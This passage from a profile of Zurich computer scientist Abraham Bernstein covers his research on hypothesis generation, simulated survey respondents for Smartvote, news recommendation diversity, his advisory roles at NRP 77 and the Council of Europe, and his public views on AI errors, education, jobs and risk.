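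A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified each paper as dependent on an earlier one, inspired by it, or irrelevant to it. The researchers made faulty chains of papers by swapping in irrelevant ones from the same year. They trained a much smaller model, with 3.8 billion parameters, to tell sound chains from faulty ones and to find where the faulty ones break. To generate a hypothesis, the trained model selects a sound chain from a noisy set of papers and gives its reasoning, so a researcher can check where the idea came from.

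Training improved the model's ability to recognise sound chains by an average of 22 points on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The hypotheses improved much less, with their score for grounding in the evidence rising from 0.305 to 0.327. Experts, including clinicians, rated the hypotheses above 3.5 out of 5 for feasibility and impact, though the hypotheses may still be false.

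The training data is another weakness. Vasu and colleagues found that the large model's judgments matched an expert's only about 63% of the time in a sample of 50. The small model may therefore have learned some of the large model's mistakes about which papers build on which.

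## The Digital Society Initiative, research on democracy and advice on AI

Alongside his technical research, Bernstein has spent much of the past decade getting other disciplines to study how digital technology affects society. In 2016 he and nine other researchers, from all seven faculties of the University of Zurich, founded the Digital Society Initiative (DSI). They were convinced that digitalization required the expertise of other disciplines as well as informatics. For example, if a court buys software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, a computer scientist can measure how often it is right, but a lawyer has to judge whether the defendant can contest the prediction.

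Bernstein recalled at an anniversary event in November 2026 that Michael Hengartner, then the rector, was persuaded in a 30-minute conversation. The DSI got its own rooms, and the number of professors has grown from ten to more than 300. It now has about 1,600 members in all and has led to 36 new professorships, according to Inside IT's *Zürcher Digital Society Initiative feiert Jubiläum* (2026). Inside IT, a Swiss technology news site, discloses under the article that it publishes columns by DSI researchers.

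The professorships are the best evidence of the DSI's influence, because a new chair is a lasting cost to the university, whereas a professor can join an initiative and do little. The university might have created some of the chairs anyway, since universities generally were hiring in this area. Michael Schaepman, the present rector, joked that many of the new chairs have "Digital" in their titles, that the next batch will probably have "AI", and that their holders may later go back to the plain name of their discipline.

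The DSI also had an effect outside the university. Silvia Steiner, the canton's education minister, said at the same event that it had inspired her to found DIZH, which promotes research and teaching on digitalization at the canton's universities. Bernstein sits on DIZH's management board, according to DIZH's *How is AI changing work, education and trust?*

### Simulated respondents for a political survey

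Before the 2023 national elections, Smartvote, the main Swiss voting advice application, asked voters 75 political questions. In the canton of Zurich, 1,029 candidates had answered the same questions, and Smartvote recommended the ones whose answers were closest to the voter's. Many people give up before the end, so the order of the questions matters.

An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question based on the previous answers. If nearly everyone who wants stricter farming rules also wants higher fuel taxes, a voter who has answered one of these questions hardly needs to be asked the other. But a program can only detect this pattern from other people's answers, so the first users of a new survey get badly chosen questions. This is known as the cold start problem.

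*Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could substitute for missing respondents. Bernstein was the last of its five authors.

#### How the program chooses a question

The program places people with similar answers close together on a two-dimensional map. For each question, it then estimates how likely a person at each point on the map is to agree. It can use a new user's first few answers to estimate their position and predict their remaining answers.

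If p is the predicted probability that the user agrees with a question, the program asks the one with the highest value of

G = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.9, so the program asks the question whose answer is most uncertain.

#### What GPT-4 knew about Swiss parties

The researchers told GPT-4 that it was a member of a particular Swiss party and asked it to rate each of the 75 statements from 0 to 100. They did this 50 times for each of the eight main parties, which gave 400 simulated party members. GPT-4 failed to give a usable number only 109 times in 30,000.

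They then measured how far these answers were from the average answers of each party's real candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean distance was 0.165 for the simulated members and 0.191 for the real candidates. GPT-4 was closer to the party line in six of the eight parties, all except the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP.

This shows that GPT-4 could estimate the parties' positions fairly well, but not that it can imitate their members. Real candidates disagree with one another, so most of them are some distance from their party's average. A well-informed guess at the average, repeated 50 times, would score better than all of them on this test. The simulated members were too much alike, even when the researchers raised the setting that makes GPT-4's output more random. They were also too moderate, and GPT-4 blurred the differences between neighbouring parties. Only 37% of its Social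 Democrats and 17% of its Centre party members were closest to their own party's average.

Voters are more mixed than candidates, so the researchers also made 1,200 artificial voters by blending the parties' answers. They began with an exaggerated version of each party's answers, then gave each voter a random set of party weights that added up to 1. If a voter is half Green, 30% Social Democrat and 20% Centre, and these parties' answers to a question are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the voter's answer is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.77.

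#### The simulation

Next, the researchers simulated a survey with the recorded answers of 1,000 Smartvote users. Each user answered a limited number of questions, and the program predicted the rest. It updated its model after every five users. The researchers compared the 36 candidates the program would recommend with the 36 it would recommend if it knew all 75 answers. Zurich has 36 seats in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament.

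With 30 questions per user, the simulated data helped the earliest users a great deal:

| Starting data | Error in predicted answers | Share of the final 36 candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 24.8% |
| 400 simulated party members | 0.327 | 42.3% |
| 1,200 artificial voters | 0.315 | 43.2% |

So the first users would have seen about 16 of their 36 best matches instead of nine. The advantage faded as real answers came in. The program that started with nothing caught up with the best version at predicting answers after 175 users, and at recommending candidates after 485.

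For predicting answers, how soon the program without starting data caught up depended mainly on the total number of answers collected. It took 895 users answering five questions each, or 85 users answering 45 each, which is about 4,500 and 3,800 answers respectively. Recommendations followed no such simple rule. With five answers per user, the program caught up after only 290 users, probably because even a good model can't pick the right candidates from so few answers.

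Discarding the simulated data quickly also helped. In the setting with 30 questions, replacing all of it within 50 to 100 users worked best. This improved results even for later users, because the program had asked the early ones more useful questions.

#### Where the method would be useful

Smartvote has little need for the method. Its candidates fill in the questionnaire before the voters do, so the program can learn from their answers, which Bachmann and his co-authors used as their benchmark for ideal starting data. Even without the candidates' answers, 485 users would be less than 2% of the 25,783 Zurich voters in the data set. The method makes more sense for a small survey with no candidates, such as a city's consultation in which residents rate one another's proposals.

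The best version also used information that a real survey would lack, because the researchers matched the mix of parties among the artificial voters to the results of the 2023 election. Nobody knows the results while people are still using a voting advice application. Data from an earlier election or a poll would probably work nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

Bias is a more serious concern. All versions of the program steered users towards moderate candidates when they had only some of the users' answers. With five answers per user, the version that started from the simulated party members had a significantly stronger moderate bias than the one that started with nothing. With 45 answers, it had a weaker one. The five-answer result matters more because an adaptive questionnaire is meant to serve people who answer few questions. Bachmann and colleagues nevertheless write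 in their discussion of limitations that the simulated data did not make the bias worse.

A newer model than GPT-4 may know more about small parties, but it may not predict survey answers more accurately. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the polling firm Verasight reports that neither a stronger model nor more information about each person reliably improved the accuracy of its 2026 predictions of Americans' survey answers. Verasight has a commercial interest in the question. Its task was also harder, because it wanted to replace real answers, while the Zurich group only wanted a reasonable order for the first few hundred questionnaires.

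### How far voters can rely on the advice

About 76% of Smartvote users leave some questions unanswered, and they don't know how much their recommendations would change if they answered the rest. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that estimates this. It fills in the missing answers in many plausible ways and checks how often the same candidates rank highest. Its estimates were off by 6.3 percentage points on average, compared with 10.2 for an ordinary progress bar. The researchers then recruited 130 people in Zurich for an experiment and excluded 27 who had misunderstood the instructions or taken an implausible amount of time. People who saw a preview of their likely candidates answered 68 questions on average, while those who saw nothing answered 56. Those who saw an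 accurate certainty bar answered 63, but those whose bar rose too fast stopped after 49. The groups had only about 20 people each, but it is striking that participants said the display had not influenced them.

Both papers treat the recommendations after 75 questions as the correct ones. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues at ETH Zurich give reason to doubt this in *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025). They used Smartvote data from two national elections to look for ways to manipulate the results. Changing the method of matching voters with candidates could shift a party's recommendation rate by up to 105%. Choosing questions to suit a party could get it recommended more than three and a half times as often.

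These are worst cases that assume bad intent, but honest designers have to make the same choices. Until 2025, Smartvote measured the straight-line distance between a voter's answers and a candidate's. It now adds up the differences question by question, according to Smartvote's *Voting recommendation*. Bernstein's group already used this second method on the 2023 data, so its "final" recommendations may differ from those that voters saw at the time. A certainty bar at 100% therefore means only that more answers won't change the list, and another equally reasonable questionnaire might produce a different list.

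The finding about questions is directly relevant to adaptive questionnaires, in which a program chooses the questions. A slight political slant in the program would be hard to notice because each voter sees a different set.

### Diversity in news recommendation

News apps raise a similar problem, because an app that recommends articles like those a person has already read may never show them a good argument for the other side. In a 2021 manifesto, *Diversity in news recommendation*, Bernstein and researchers from law, communication science and other fields discussed what such apps should aim for instead. His group then built recommenders that put some of these ideas into practice. One of them, D-RDW (2025), uses random walks. A basic random walk goes from a reader to an article they have read, then to someone else who read it, then to another article that person read. Longer walks reach articles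 further from the reader's usual choices.

The group also built Informfully, an open-source platform on which other researchers can test recommenders with real users. Such tests are useful because people may not read the varied list an algorithm produces.

In an undated interview (Watts, *AI for Society*), Bernstein said the main finding of an experiment was that people who got news from diverse sources were more likely to accept other opinions, even those they disagreed with. He was probably referring to *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, a user study his group published in 2022.

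When Watts asked whether it is manipulation if AI decides what people read, Bernstein said no, because every news outlet selects what it prints. That is true, but everybody sees the same front page, so critics can examine it and object, while only the reader sees a personalized selection. His answer would be more convincing if the publisher disclosed the recommender's rules.

### Advice to governments

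Bernstein has held two main advisory positions. In the larger, he was president of the steering committee for NRP 77, a national research programme on digital transformation, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's programme page, *NRP 77 "Digital Transformation"*. The Swiss government chooses the subjects of such programmes, and the foundation runs them. The government launched this one in September 2018, and the first 37 projects began in January 2020, according to the foundation's *NRP 77 "Digital Transformation" starts with 37 projects*.

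The programme, which has ended, ran 46 projects between 2020 and 2025 on a budget of 30 million Swiss francs, and the steering committee presented the results on 28 May 2026. The Swiss National Science Foundation's press release, *National Research Programme* (2026), still calls Bernstein president, but the university's interview with him that day calls him the former chair. According to the University of Zurich's *Societal Digitalization*, the teams produced over 300 reports and the programme made 12 recommendations.

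The overall message was that politicians, companies and the public must shape digital transformation together. This is uncontroversial but gives ministers little guidance, so the more specific results are more useful. For example, the Swiss National Science Foundation reports that women tend to underestimate their digital skills and so are less likely to apply for jobs that require those skills. It also concludes that AI helps in hospitals only if nurses and doctors take part in developing it.

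In Blöchlinger's interview, *We need a culture for addressing AI errors*, Bernstein described a project that studied an AI system in the emergency department of the Inselspital, Bern's university hospital. The project found that the system did not improve decisions or bring any other benefit. He also mentioned a more hopeful project on intensive care in Zurich.

His other office was at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union and then had 47 member states. The Council of Europe (2018) lists him as one of the 13 members of MSI-AUT, its expert committee on human rights, automated data processing and AI. The committee's mandate ran from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2019. It first met on 6 and 7 March 2018, and Bernstein is on the Council's list of participants for that meeting.

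The Council of Europe's terms of reference set the committee's membership at seven government representatives and six independent experts. Bernstein was probably one of the independent experts, because an official from the Swiss communications office was also a member.

The committee's main product was a legally non-binding recommendation to governments on how algorithmic systems affect human rights. The committee finished the text on 4 November 2019. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed it "with great enthusiasm" and praised the expertise behind it. The Council of Europe issued the recommendation on 8 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Agence Europe's *Committee of Ministers publishes guidelines to prevent human rights violations* reported its call for a "precautionary approach" to algorithms that governments were using against the virus.

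The Council of Europe's *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing* also lists a 2019 declaration on how algorithms can manipulate people, a study on responsibility for AI systems and another on defamation law. It is unclear what Bernstein contributed to any of these. Joe McNamee and Pierluigi Perri were responsible for drafting the recommendation, and Karen Yeung for the study on AI.

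### Public positions on AI

Bernstein has signed two joint texts on AI policy since ChatGPT appeared. Neither is a reliable guide to his personal opinions.

In October 2024 he and four co-authors published a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, "We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI". The first author was the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi. They distinguished four narratives, which Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarizes:

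- Future AI could escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction.
- Developers should go as fast as possible, because the benefits far outweigh the risks.
- Present harms, such as deepfakes and unequal access, deserve priority over speculative ones.
- Governments should deal with present and existential risks together.

The paper reports that 46% of news articles about generative AI were negative. It warns that a dominant narrative can distort research and policy, and that each narrative may serve somebody's commercial or political interests. It calls for independent research on the origins and effects of these narratives. The request is sensible, but it leaves open which narrative is closest to the truth, since a company with a commercial reason to talk about extinction may still be right about the risk.

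The other text is a DSI position paper by Bernstein, Cordoba and colleagues, in *AI in Education, Research, and Innovation*. It came out of a three-day workshop in August 2023 and has 20 authors, including employees of Google and the bank UBS. Bernstein and two others did the final editing. Bernstein and his co-authors recommend that universities replace many large lectures with online material and small discussions, and that every student have an "AI-Buddy", a program that explains material, suggests courses and finds study partners. In a survey of 926 Zurich students in March 2024, 64.5% said they would probably use an AI-Buddy, and only 14% had learned about AI tools from their lecturers.

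The authors also ask universities to identify "AI-hard" skills, which they define as skills that AI is unlikely to take over. Their list includes critical thinking, teamwork and acting under uncertainty. But they also describe it as a list of skills that universities must keep teaching, which is a different criterion. They point out that schools still teach mental arithmetic, although machines have been better at it for decades. The second definition is safer because it doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

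Bernstein made the same argument in his own name in *Teaching is Set to Become More Interactive and Intensive*. He told von Däniken that people still need to practise things that machines do better, because this helps them judge whether a machine's answer is plausible. He also said that lecturers would need time to redesign their courses.

#### Errors and regulation

In his fullest recent statement, a May 2026 interview with Blöchlinger, Bernstein says "trust" is the wrong word for machines and prefers "appropriate reliance". Because statistical methods always make some errors, he says, people should use facts and their own experience with an AI system to decide how much to rely on it for a particular task. A doctor might accept a system's reading of one kind of scan and check every reading of another.

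He added that people should be able to challenge an AI system's decisions, that somebody must be clearly responsible for its mistakes, and that medical AI must be tested systematically, like a new drug, to show that it improves treatment. These views fit well with his work for the Council of Europe, but they are fairly general. For instance, he did not say who should pay when a doctor follows bad advice from a program, an issue on which hospitals and manufacturers are likely to disagree.

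#### Jobs

According to the University of Zurich's *AI in Focus*, Bernstein told a Swiss Sunday newspaper in October 2025 that the truth lies between the forecasts of experts who expect AI only to change jobs and those who expect mass unemployment. He also said that flexibility will be crucial. In the 2026 interview, he said he would worry more about losing his job to somebody who uses AI well than to AI itself.

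He supported this with an MIT meta-analysis, in which a person working with AI did better than either alone in about 42% of cases. This supports his view less than it seems to, because in the other 58% the pair did no better than the better of the two alone, which was sometimes the AI. Nor does his distinction protect many jobs. If one lawyer with AI can do the work of three, the other two lose their jobs to a colleague because of AI. He also cited estimates that AI raises productivity by about 4%, which fit his moderate view better, though they may be a poor guide to the effects of later systems that can do whole tasks without a person.

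#### Catastrophic risk

Bernstein appears to have taken no public position on whether advanced AI could escape human control, or on whether governments should limit or pause its development. The 2024 comment describes the debate without taking a side, and his interviews of 2025 and 2026 deal with errors, education and work. In the interview with Watts, he defines responsible AI broadly enough to include these questions. He wants developers to keep asking what the world is like, what it could be and what it should be.
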